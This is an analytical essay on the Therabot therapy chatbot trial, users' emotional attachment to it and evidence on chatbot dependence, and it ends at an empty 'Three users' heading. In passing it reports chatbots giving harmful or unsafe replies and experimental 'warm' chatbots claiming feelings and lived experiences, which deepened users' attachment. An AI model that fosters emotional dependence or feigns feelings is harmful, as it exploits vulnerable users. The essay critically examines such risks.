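# Nicholas Jacobson on Emotional Attachment to AI Therapy Chatbots and Reliance on Them

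## Therabot, its trial and the bond its users formed

Nicholas Jacobson is a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College who studies how software can assess and treat mental illness. He and the psychiatrist Michael Heinz developed Therabot, a chatbot that conducts psychotherapy by text on a patient's phone. Therabot uses a language model to compose each reply, whereas most earlier therapy chatbots followed a tree of prewritten replies. In March 2025 they and their colleagues published the first randomized trial of a generative chatbot as a treatment for clinical-level mental health symptoms. Symptoms fell, as Jacobson had expected, but he had not expected users to bond with the software about as strongly as patients bond with human therapists. He has since defended such a bond as necessary for therapy to work, provided that the treatment is based on evidence and the bot keeps to a professional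 role. The opposing fear is that people will come to depend on a therapist that is always available.

Work on Therabot began in 2019, and it is still a research tool. In July, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) described it as in beta testing, with several trials finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it into use eventually. In August, the local newspaper Valley News (2026) reported that Therabot was available only in approved research studies, and that Heinz could not say when, or whether, it would reach the market. Most of what the public knows about how people responded to Therabot comes from these two developers, which is a reason to give the trial's numbers more weight than the interviews.

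### How the team trained it

In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, Jacobson described two failed predecessors of Therabot. The researchers trained the first model on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums. When they typed that they felt depressed and asked what to do, it produced a first-person reply about struggling to get out of bed and wanting life to be over. They trained the second on thousands of psychotherapy training videos. It typed "mm hmm" and, within about five turns, traced the user's problems to their parents. The team's clinicians were happy with about one reply in ten.

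The team wrote its own training examples. Members worked chapter by chapter through treatment manuals that had already worked in randomized trials and wrote both sides of imaginary sessions, inventing the patient's problem and personality and the reply an expert would want to give. A second team member reviewed every dialogue. Most of the material came from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which treats disorders by changing the habits of thought and behavior that sustain them. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on the project. By Jacobson's account, clinicians approved about 90% of Therabot's replies six months before ChatGPT appeared. The team spent the next two years trying to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with losing weight as a user with an eating disorder might, and wrote new training examples wherever it succeeded.

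They used these dialogues to fine-tune existing language models, which means training them further so that the models themselves change and not just their instructions. Jacobson told the journalist Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the trial used two open models, Falcon and Llama 2, but Valley News reported that Dartmouth had trained its own model "from scratch". Jacobson also uses that phrase, but to describe the dataset, and his account is the one to follow.

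### The trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. All had screened positive for major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets the treatment only after the study ends. For four weeks the app prompted its users once a day to start a conversation. The prompts then stopped, but users could keep using the app for another four weeks. Only seven people dropped out.

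On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group's scores fell by 6.13 points in four weeks, compared with 2.63 points in the waitlist group. Anxiety and weight concerns also fell further with Therabot, and all three differences remained at eight weeks. Dartmouth's widely quoted figures (reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety, and 19% in concerns about body image and weight) measure change only within the Therabot group, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

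The waitlist was a weak comparison. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, pointed out that ChatGPT, or even Tetris, might have produced similar effects. For the bond, the waitlist offers no comparison, since the people on it had no therapist to rate. Everything the trial found about attachment therefore comes from one group, who had answered an advertisement for a chatbot study. In a Medscape report that the blog Awesome Capital reposted as *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, said that people who volunteer for such a trial may already find the technology appealing. He also suspected a novelty effect, which would not wear off in four or eight weeks.

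Staff read Therabot's messages, but accounts differ on whether they did so before or after users received them. The New York Times, in an article that The Star reprinted as *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, reported that a person reviewed every message before it was sent. Jacobson describes reading messages afterward. He says that he and others on the team read every exchange during the first half of the trial, and that he usually got to a message within about an hour. Robert Meadows, who discussed the paper for The Mental Elf in *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, also describes staff checking messages after they were sent. Review must have come after sending, because the trial reported that staff contacted users 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, which they would not have needed to do if someone had held the reply back. Jacobson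 recalled that some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and the bot gave them treatment advice, when the team would have wanted it to send them to a doctor. Staff stepped in another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts.

Participants had agreed at enrollment that researchers would read their transcripts, so they knew a medical school was supervising the chatbot when they reported a bond with it. Some of the trust they felt may have been in Dartmouth rather than in the chatbot.

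### How strong the bond was

Psychotherapists call the working relationship between patient and therapist the therapeutic alliance, or working alliance. *CARE* (2026), a paper on measuring the alliance with language models, gives the standard definition, which goes back to the psychologist Edward Bordin in 1979. It has three parts: agreement on the goals of therapy, agreement on the tasks that will achieve them, and an emotional bond between patient and therapist. The usual questionnaire is the short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI-SR). Patients rate twelve statements, four for each part, from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"), and their score is the average. *Working Alliance in Blended Versus Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioral Treatment*, a study of patients with depression, quotes some of the items, including "We are working towards mutually agreed upon goals" for goals and,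 for tasks, a statement about whether the patient believes the way of working on the problem is correct. The Dartmouth team gave users the same questionnaire, with Therabot in the therapist's place.

Two-thirds of the score, then, concerns goals and tasks. A user who gave those eight statements the top mark and all four bond statements the lowest would average 3.67. Nobody is likely to answer that way, but the example shows why the total shouldn't be read as a measure of affection.

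Therabot's users rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on average, roughly midway between "fairly often" and "very often". Heinz and colleagues called this "comparable to norms reported in an outpatient psychotherapy sample", and Jacobson has called the two nearly identical. Dartmouth and the medical press repeated the comparison without giving the norm, so their readers cannot tell how close the two figures are. Jacobson told Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*, that the alliance was strong, but *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of the field, rates the same figure as moderate.

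Research on two earlier chatbots offers a comparison with human-led therapy, but only on the bond part of the questionnaire. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) reports a bond score of 3.84 among users of Woebot, a CBT chatbot whose maker employed all the authors. MobiHealthNews, in *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human*, gives the bond scores for human-led CBT as 4.0 in individual sessions and 3.8 in groups. Therabot's 3.59 is a total score and shouldn't be compared with that 4.0, because bond scores can be well above totals. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022), some of whose authors worked for the company behind that CBT chatbot, reports a bond score of 3.98 and a total of 3.64.

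The Wysa total is slightly higher than Therabot's, and people gave it within five days of installing the app. Either an alliance with a chatbot forms very fast, or the questionnaire partly measures the goodwill of people who have just found something that might help, or both. Therabot's average is ordinary for a therapy chatbot, and without a trial comparing the two kinds of bot, we cannot credit it to the years experts spent writing dialogue.

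Therabot users' scores varied more than Wysa users' scores. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average, was 1.27 for Therabot, large for a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.81 for Wysa. One standard deviation below Therabot's mean of 3.59 is 2.32, not far above "sometimes", and one above is 4.86, nearly the maximum. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 1.9, which would require every user to score either 1 or 5. Therabot's was two-thirds of that. If the scores followed a bell curve (they cannot quite, as the scale stops at 5), about a third of Therabot's users would have scored below 3, compared with roughly a fifth of Wysa's.

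The comparison with human therapists therefore holds on average, but rather few users were close to that average. Some reported an alliance about as close as the questionnaire can record, while a sizable minority reported little alliance. Users also did not need to mistake the bot for a person to form a good alliance with it. They rated Therabot's similarity to a real therapist at 4.9 out of 7, well below the 6.4 they gave it for ease of use.

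### How people used it

Of those who received Therabot, 95% interacted with it. On average they sent 260 messages, used it on 24 days and spent 6.18 hours with it, or about 11 messages and 15 minutes per day of use. Jacobson likens the total to eight therapy sessions, which would be about 46 minutes each, though patients used Therabot in short stretches when they wanted to.

These figures must cover the full eight weeks of the trial, plus a few days for at least one person. The summary that Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health published labels them "4-weeks", but it also gives the highest number of days as 60. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, in Psychiatric News, reports the messages and hours over the study period, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports the hours "throughout the trial". The period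 matters because 24 days is three days a week over eight weeks but six days a week over four.

The number of messages participants sent also varied widely, from 1 to 1,557, with a mean of about 260. A few heavy users can raise a mean considerably, so the typical user probably sent fewer than that.

The best measure of attachment would be how often people opened the app without a prompt. Jacobson says they did so "frequently" and takes this as a sign of the bond, but the published totals do not separate prompted from unprompted use, or the first four weeks from the second. The prompts ran for 28 days, so the one person, out of about a hundred, who used the app on 60 days must have opened it without a prompt on at least 32 of them.

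### What Jacobson saw in the transcripts

Much of what users wrote concerned common therapy topics, including symptoms, body image, breakups, a divorce, trouble at work and unemployment. People who could not sleep messaged Therabot in the middle of the night, and some asked it for advice just before a situation they dreaded. Jacobson could see no therapeutic purpose in other messages. Users gave the bot nicknames, such as Thera, and wrote during the day "just to check in". Several told it that they loved it, and it replied by asking about their feelings. Heinz told Valley News that some users who had formed an alliance with the bot seemed disappointed to lose it when the study closed.

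These observations come without counts. "Some users" and "multiple people" could mean four or forty, and Jacobson has not said whether the people who declared their love were also the ones who wrote at night or sent a thousand messages. The transcripts show that some people treated with a chatbot of this kind form such attachments, but not how common the attachments were or whether they helped or harmed those people.

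Jacobson told Hepburn for *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that the improvement in symptoms did not surprise him, although he called its size "astounding" when he spoke to Tomasi. He was surprised by the strength of the bond and by the check-ins. He had expected people to use Therabot as a tool, with some purpose in mind, but they started conversations that had none, almost as if they were spending time with a friend. In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), he added that the team had not foreseen how often people would turn to it, and gave the messages about insomnia as an example. He guesses that this happened because people felt comfortable with a listener that would not judge them. The strong bond was less surprising in light of earlier chatbot research, since Darcy and colleagues had reported near-human bond scores for Woebot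 four years before.

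## Why Jacobson thinks the bond is necessary

Hepburn asked Jacobson how he makes sure that Therabot's users remember they are not forming an emotional connection with it. Jacobson replied that users do form an attachment to Therabot, and that he regards this as "fundamentally the only way that they could benefit from it". On What's Your Problem? he called the bond "a necessary ingredient for this to work".

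Jacobson starts from the finding that patients of human therapists tend to improve more when they report a stronger alliance. Therabot's users answered the same questionnaire and reported an alliance close to the norm for human therapists. He infers that the bond is probably part of the reason Therabot helped them, and concludes that designers should preserve it. He treats the first two points as established, but calls the inference "my suspicion" and says it needs more work. Readers can easily overlook that hedge next to a stronger phrase like "the only way".

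### Alliance and outcome in human therapy

The best-known estimate of the link comes from a meta-analysis that Christoph Flückiger and colleagues published in 2018. It pooled the results of nearly 300 studies and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the success of treatment, according to *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025).

A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and 1 means they are perfectly related. Squaring 0.278 gives about 0.08, so differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in patients' outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-median alliance will also have an above-median outcome, compared with 41% of patients with a below-median alliance. That difference is modest, but predicting who will benefit from therapy is hard. Torous, who criticized the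 Therabot trial's comparison group, agrees with Jacobson here. He told the New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the alliance is often one of the best predictors of success, whatever the style of therapy.

None of this shows that the alliance makes patients better. A patient who feels less depressed after two sessions may think well of the therapist by the third because of that improvement. Some people may also find it easier both to trust a therapist and to recover. *Causal Relationships Between the Use of AI, Therapeutic Alliance, and Job Engagement*, a paper on psychological practitioners, cites research in which the alliance predicted outcome even after allowing for patients' characteristics and whether they did their homework. That research helps address the possibility that trusting patients recover more easily, but not the possibility that early improvement strengthens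 the alliance.

To deal with early improvement, researchers have to measure the alliance early and allow for any progress the patient has already made. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression*, a systematic review, describes one study that did this with patients who used an internet program alongside their usual care. Those who reported a stronger alliance after three weeks had a larger reduction in symptoms, and the link held when the researchers controlled for early change. Two other studies in the review had conflicting results. In one, the alliance predicted outcome when patients combined a digital program with a therapist, but not in ordinary face-to-face therapy. In the other, the alliance at six weeks predicted outcome only in face-to-face therapy, though by twelve weeks it did so in both groups. Jacobson's argument depends on evidence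 about treatment delivered partly by software, and that evidence is thinner and less consistent.

Even a causal link of this size would not make a strong bond necessary, since about two in five patients with a below-median alliance still have better-than-median outcomes. Jacobson may mean something weaker, since he spoke to Hepburn of "some degree of attachment and reliance and trust". Therabot's methods do need some trust. For social anxiety, it guides users through exposure, in which they gradually enter situations they fear until they learn that the distress passes. Few people would try that on the advice of a chatbot they distrusted.

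However, that kind of trust is very different from nicknames and declarations of love. Jacobson told the podcast host John Moe, in *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, that digital treatments can help without generative AI, and that programs have been offering people behavioral strategies for about 30 years. If those programs work, people can benefit from software without the kind of bond he saw in Therabot's transcripts.

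### What the score means when the therapist is software

Moe respectfully told Jacobson that he was wrong and that nobody can bond with a robot, which is only "a bunch of data". Jacobson answered that the trial had shown otherwise. Users checked in on Therabot as they might on a person, and he saw feelings of intimacy in what they wrote. He granted that people had reported a kind of alliance with earlier digital tools, but he likened it to fondness for a hammer that does its job. He said Therabot's users treated it as something they could trust and work with. Moe suggested that they had come to think of a non-living thing as alive. Jacobson agreed that people anthropomorphized it, but he did not think a bond depended on that, and he was sure everybody knew it was a bot.

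Moe thinks of a bond as a relationship between two parties, while Jacobson thinks of it as a feeling the user has. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of what YouTube viewers think of AI mental health support, draws the same distinction when it warns that an alliance with AI may reflect users' projection rather than "authentic mutuality". Jacobson's argument can hold even if the bond isn't mutual. Patients who rate a human therapist also report only their own side of the bond, and their trust may be what helps them.

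A harder problem is that the same answer may not mean the same thing for Therabot as for a human therapist. One item on the questionnaire asks whether the therapist cares about the patient. A patient can be right or wrong about that with a human therapist, but if Therabot has no feelings, a user who gives it a high mark must be reporting something else, perhaps that its replies sounded caring or that it was useful. Agreement on goals may also be easier to reach with software. Jacobson told Moe that Therabot starts on whatever problem the user brings, without the hours of assessment that a psychologist might want first, so there is less to disagree about. *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of a Polish-language chatbot called Fido, reports that the items on goals and tasks fitted poorly because the user, not Fido, set both during the conversation. The researchers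 therefore also scored the bond items separately.

Scores for other chatbots suggest that the questionnaire measures much more than a relationship. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) surveyed 527 people who had signed up for Clare, a chatbot that speaks with its users by phone and draws on CBT. (The paper's listed affiliations include Clare's maker.) Three to five days later, 348 of them rated their alliance with Clare, having had to complete only an introductory call of about three to six minutes. Their average rating was 3.76, higher than Therabot's 3.59. More anxious, depressed or lonely people tended to give higher ratings. A few minutes on the phone cannot build much of a relationship, so much of that score was probably hope, relief or a good first impression. The researchers doubt how far such scores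 can be compared with scores for human therapists.

The same team followed these users in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026). Of the 348 users, 53 kept using Clare and completed the four-week questionnaire. The 295 who dropped out had reported a stronger early alliance on average, with a score that works out to about 3.86, compared with 3.20 for those who stayed. Among the 53, those who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance (correlations of about −0.3). This casts doubt on Jacobson's view that frequent use of Therabot is a sign of the bond, although the sample is small and Clare's users sent far fewer messages than Therabot's.

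If Jacobson's contrast with the hammer is right, people should form a different and probably stronger bond with a generative chatbot than with a scripted one. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports a relevant randomized trial run by the company behind Woebot. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, all employees of the company at the time, gave 160 adults either a generative or a rule-based version of one program for two weeks, without telling them which. On the bond items, the generative version scored 3.8 after three days and the rule-based version 3.6. By the end both scored 3.9, even though users reported that the generative version summed up their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rule-based version.

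The trial was too small to rule out a difference of about a third of a point in either direction. It also limited the language model to a few set exercises and automatically checked every reply, so Therabot's freer conversation might have more effect. Participants may not have noticed much difference between the versions. In the generative group 66% correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rule-based group, as would be expected if about two-thirds of people in both groups guessed "generative".

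People can also feel more for scripted chatbots than the fondness one has for a tool. Xu asked 26 university students to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in either order, and interviewed them every week. Both chatbots relied mainly on prewritten paths at the time. Eighteen students described a bond with at least one of the bots, though for some it was tentative. Whether they bonded depended partly on whether they found the bot's advice effective, so here too the benefit may have come before the bond.

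Therabot's score therefore shows that its users thought well of it, in roughly the terms patients use for a therapist, but not that they had the kind of relationship whose link with recovery Flückiger and colleagues measured. Jacobson has to rely on the transcripts to support the claim that Therabot inspired something deeper than other software does.

### Whether the bond explains the improvement

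Even if the score measures a real alliance, the trial cannot show that the alliance contributed to the fall in symptoms. Unlike people on the waitlist, people with Therabot learned CBT techniques, had something to turn to when they felt bad, got daily prompts, knew that researchers were reading their messages, and formed a bond. Any of these could have produced some of the difference between the groups. Torous's remark about ChatGPT and Tetris matters most here, because a game of Tetris would provide at least the distraction that Therabot did.

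Jacobson told the New York Times that the comparison was "reasonable enough", because most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment. He also pointed out to Moe that people on the waitlist were free to seek therapy or medication elsewhere. These points fairly address whether Therabot improves on what people usually have, but not why it helped.

Jacobson next wants to run a trial comparing Therabot with human therapists. It would show how well Therabot works, but patients in both groups would probably form a bond, so similar results would not show how much the bond had contributed. He told Moe that it would also be worthwhile to compare Therabot with ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a therapist by turning people's statements back on them. ELIZA offers attention without any CBT, and its users grew attached to it. If they bonded with it but did not get better, that would be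 evidence that a bond alone is not enough. A more direct test would give everyone the same CBT exercises and vary only how warmly the bot delivers them. The Woebot trial came close to that design, but bond scores were the same for both versions of the bot, so it could not show what a stronger bond would do.

An easier test would be to check whether the users who reported a stronger alliance improved more. The Dartmouth team should already have the data, but nobody appears to have published that analysis. The trial is well suited to it because its alliance scores varied so widely. With about 100 users pooled across the three diagnostic groups, the team would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation as large as the one in human therapy. If they found no correlation, Jacobson's suspicion would look much weaker. A positive correlation would support it, though the team would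 still have to rule out that users warmed to the bot because they were already improving.

The closest published figures come from the Clare follow-up, in which Schäfer and colleagues found correlations between -0.20 and 0.20 for alliance with depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety. But they compared alliance with how people felt at four weeks, not with how much they had improved. With 53 people, a correlation of 0.20 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45, so the results are consistent with no link at all or with one as strong as in human therapy.

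### His conditions for keeping the bond

Jacobson hopes that Therabot will eventually reach far more people than a trial can. He published an essay in Science on July 16, 2026, as a finalist for a prize for research that uses AI. Dartmouth says the essay is about expanding access to personalized, evidence-based psychotherapy, and quotes his forecast that "this intervention could lead to a regime change in the field".

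Jacobson defends the bond only under certain conditions. In April 2025 Jacob Goldstein, the host of What's Your Problem?, asked whether the strength of the bond gave him any pause. Jacobson said that it would if the treatment were not evidence-based. He criticized developers who simply instruct a general-purpose model to act as a therapist, and said their products look polished, which makes the dangerous ones harder to spot. He also told the New York Times that the bond is an asset as long as the chatbot enforces appropriate boundaries.

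The demand for evidence-based treatment follows from Jacobson's theory. If trust leads people to act on a therapist's advice, it will lead them to act on bad advice too. The alliance questionnaire doesn't measure whether the advice is good, so a charming bot with no tested treatment could score as well as Therabot.

But a treatment can meet that condition without the bond contributing to its effect. CBT techniques might have helped Therabot's users, with their affection for the bot developing as a by-product. The right design depends on whether the bond is an active ingredient. If it is, a colder bot would treat people less well. If the bond is only a by-product, a plainer bot would help them just as much and give them less to become attached to.

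## Where attachment becomes dependence

When Hepburn asked him about dependence, Jacobson said that users need an attachment to Therabot. Hepburn had brought up OpenAI's findings on people's emotional reliance on its models and noted that people who use a chatbot as a treatment already depend on it to some degree. Jacobson does not want to take that reliance away, but he also does not want to foster the dependency people can develop on companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends or partners.

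Jacobson relies mainly on Therabot's professional role to keep attachment and dependence apart, but he gives two other reasons for thinking the risk of dependence is low. His team saw no one in the trial who seemed to be developing problematic engagement. He also thinks overuse is less likely because good therapy is hard work that leaves people exhausted.

Jacobson counts some reliance as healthy, so the amount of reliance alone does not show that something is wrong. Reliance becomes dependence when the user finds it hard to reduce and it harms them or displaces other people and activities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence in stronger terms, including intense craving, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Under either definition, a user can love a chatbot without being dependent on it.

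### What the trial could have detected

Heinz and colleagues name symptoms, the alliance, engagement and satisfaction as outcomes, none of which measures dependence. A high alliance score or a thousand messages could come from someone who is recovering or from someone who cannot stop using the chatbot. Suitable questionnaires exist. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one about needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it, and another about compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

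Jacobson's claim therefore seems to rest on what staff noticed as they read the messages. They could have spotted a user who wrote at all hours or said they couldn't cope without Therabot, but not one who had stopped calling a sister, or who kept trying and failing to stay off the app, unless that person wrote about it. Heavy use may also have looked like a good sign, because developers in this field usually worry that people will give up on their apps, not that they will use them too much. In Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025), the transcript of his interview with Moe, Jacobson said that an average of over six hours was "completely unheard of" for a digital treatment.

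The group was also small. Even if staff would have recognized every case of dependence and found none among the 106 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, Therabot's group would have only about a one-in-seven chance of including at least one such person. People with depression or anxiety may be more prone to dependence than the average ChatGPT user, but a trial this size can still easily miss an uncommon harm.

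Eight weeks is long enough for early signs of dependence to appear. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that people's sadness at the end of their chatbot conversations grew over four weeks of regular use, mainly because it rose in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The Dartmouth team could have looked for the same sign. But eight weeks is too short to show whether heavy use fades over a year or becomes entrenched. The team also had only four weeks to see how often people came back without a prompt, because the daily prompts continued until halfway through.

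### Does hard work prevent overuse?

Jacobson's second reason is plausible for much of what Therabot does. He told Moe that many chatbots simply validate whatever a user says, whereas Therabot uses Socratic questioning, asking questions until users challenge their own distorted thoughts. Challenging those thoughts takes effort, as does exposure to a feared situation, and few people would do either for fun.

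But users who wrote "just to check in" were not doing that work, and sending a greeting takes little effort. If a bot offers both hard exercises and easy company, the difficulty of the exercises won't stop anyone from overusing the bot for company. The check-ins that surprised Jacobson are therefore evidence against his argument, at least for the people who sent them.

Even a chatbot built for treatment may offer comfort more often than it demands effort. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults with depression or anxiety who used Ash, another therapy chatbot, whose maker employed some of the researchers. Using software whose judgments clinicians spot-checked, they found empathic validation in 97% of short stretches of conversation and cognitive reappraisal, in which users re-examine an unhelpful thought,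 in about 46%.

Still, most people did not keep using Ash heavily. The median participant sent about 51 messages a week during the six-week program, 1.5 a week from then until six months, and none in the six months after that. This fits Jacobson's expectation, but tiredness is only one possible explanation. Some people had recovered, while others may have left because Ash was not helping (the researchers classed 57% as non-responders). About a third of participants used Ash at least once in the last six months, and their average works out to roughly 40 messages a week. Some of them may have needed longer treatment and others may have become dependent, but it is impossible to tell which from message counts.

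The rest of the Ash results mostly favor Jacobson. After ten weeks, people reported less loneliness and more social interaction. One would expect the opposite if the bot were replacing their friends. People who reported a stronger alliance after two weeks also tended to see their depression improve more by week six. Differences in alliance accounted for about 9% of the variation in improvement, much as in human therapy. A therapist would hope to see people form a bond, improve, and then use the bot less. However, the study does not show how often all three happened to the same person. It also had no control group and included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire.

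### What studies of heavy use have found

Most research on dependence concerns general-purpose and companion chatbots. Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

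The researchers did not randomize how much people used ChatGPT, so some participants may have used it more because their lives were becoming lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Dependence started low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT. Therabot users averaged 6.18 hours over eight weeks, or about 6.6 minutes a day, so the average Therabot user was not a heavy user by comparison, though some may have been.

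Participants who trusted ChatGPT more or saw it as a friend tended to be more dependent on it by the end. This is awkward for Jacobson, who says trust is part of what a patient needs. The finding is exploratory and does not show that trust causes dependence, but it suggests that designers will struggle to encourage trust without also encouraging some dependence. The randomized comparison of topics was more favorable to him. People assigned a personal topic each day became slightly less dependent, but also slightly lonelier, than people who could talk about anything. Both differences faded among those who talked for longer.

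Kirk and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they randomized the chatbot's behavior. They gave each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and asked them to talk with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in a relationship. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised people's sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale and their intention to seek AI companionship by about the same amount, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

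The warm versions also lost much of their appeal, as people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Researchers on addiction distinguish "liking" something from "wanting" it, because people can go on craving what they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues identified this pattern in 23% of participants, whose sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. Some people would show that pattern by chance, so the difference between the randomized groups is more informative than the 23%. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, one more showed it for every 11.

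Therabot does not claim to have feelings, so it should avoid much of the effect of warmth. But it can't avoid emotional subjects, which had a separate effect in the experiment. People who discussed them relied on the chatbot nearly 9 points more than people who discussed politics, and ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health. However, the experiment involved daily chats rather than a course of CBT, and the researchers say it represents general-purpose AI used for emotional support, not AI trained for therapy.

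The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. It surveyed 439 of them again after about a year. People who used the platform intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later. Those who were more engaged at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were weak. Using the chatbot one standard deviation more intensively was associated, through reduced contact with people, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The researchers measured chatbot use and social contact in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they were seeing fewer friends.

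Dependence should be less likely on Therabot than on Character.AI, because Therabot is designed for therapy and does not play a friend. But its patients' illnesses may increase the risk, since people who are depressed or lonely have more reason to rely on something that always answers. In the Clare survey, lonelier users reported stronger alliances. The rates of dependence in these studies should not be applied to Therabot, but the studies do show what its developers should measure, above all distress at separation and time spent with other people.

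Jacobson responded cautiously to a study that linked chatbot use with symptoms of depression and anxiety. "We don't know enough about this," he said, as quoted by Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine. He wanted more studies of why certain groups are more likely to use chatbots, which is a question about who uses them rather than the effects of use. The topic list for Being Well Podcast's *AI Therapy* (2025), a long interview with him that September, includes the risks of anthropomorphizing AI but not dependence.

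### Round-the-clock access

Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who is not involved in the Therabot project, praises the chatbot's basis in CBT but worries about what he calls "unfettered access". He told Valley News that his own patients can reach him in an emergency but not just to ask a question. He limits his availability because patients who can always get an answer may come to depend on getting one.

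Catherine Liu, a professor of film and media studies, takes this further in *Mirroring and Pseudo-Empathy*, an essay in the magazine Damage in which she names Jacobson and Heinz. She argues from psychoanalysis that the limits of a session are part of the treatment. A patient may feel rejected when the hour ends and, by working through that feeling with the therapist, may learn to tolerate frustration and accept that other people have lives of their own. A therapist who is always available never gives the patient that chance. Liu complains that the Dartmouth team saw the midnight messages as a benefit and saw no problem with a design that invited them.

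In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) fears that therapy chatbots may prove as addictive as online gaming. Friends can be annoying and demanding, and people may stop bothering with them when a reliable companion is a click away. Frances acknowledges that his predictions rest mostly on intuition and experience. He also counts constant access as a benefit, since therapy can have more impact during a problem than when a patient reconstructs it later.

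The worry doesn't depend on accepting psychoanalysis, and the strongest case for it may come from CBT. Heinz would like Therabot to accompany patients through exposure exercises, which are meant to teach them that distress passes. But a patient who messages it whenever anxiety rises may conclude that the distress passed only because Therabot was there. CBT therapists call this kind of reliance a safety behavior and try to help patients gradually give it up. A bot could give excellent advice every time and still leave the patient less confident about managing alone.

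The best reply is that without Therabot, many of its users would probably have had nobody to turn to in the middle of the night, or perhaps only ChatGPT, which is also always available. Dartmouth reports that almost 75% of the people who received Therabot were having no other treatment. Geisel School of Medicine's *Many People Now Trust AI With Their Feelings* quotes Jacobson, who finds it exciting that this kind of AI is "accessible all the time". Limited hours would also be hard to reconcile with Candido's exception for emergencies, because a bot that closed at night would still have to identify urgent messages.

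Heinz accepts that constant access carries risks, and points out that over-dependence also occurs in human therapy. But a weekly appointment limits how much a patient can rely on a therapist, and Therabot has no comparable limit. Neither side has direct evidence. A trial could give everyone the same bot, randomly restrict some people to set hours (with a crisis line always open), and compare how well both groups cope after the bot is taken away.

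### Three users

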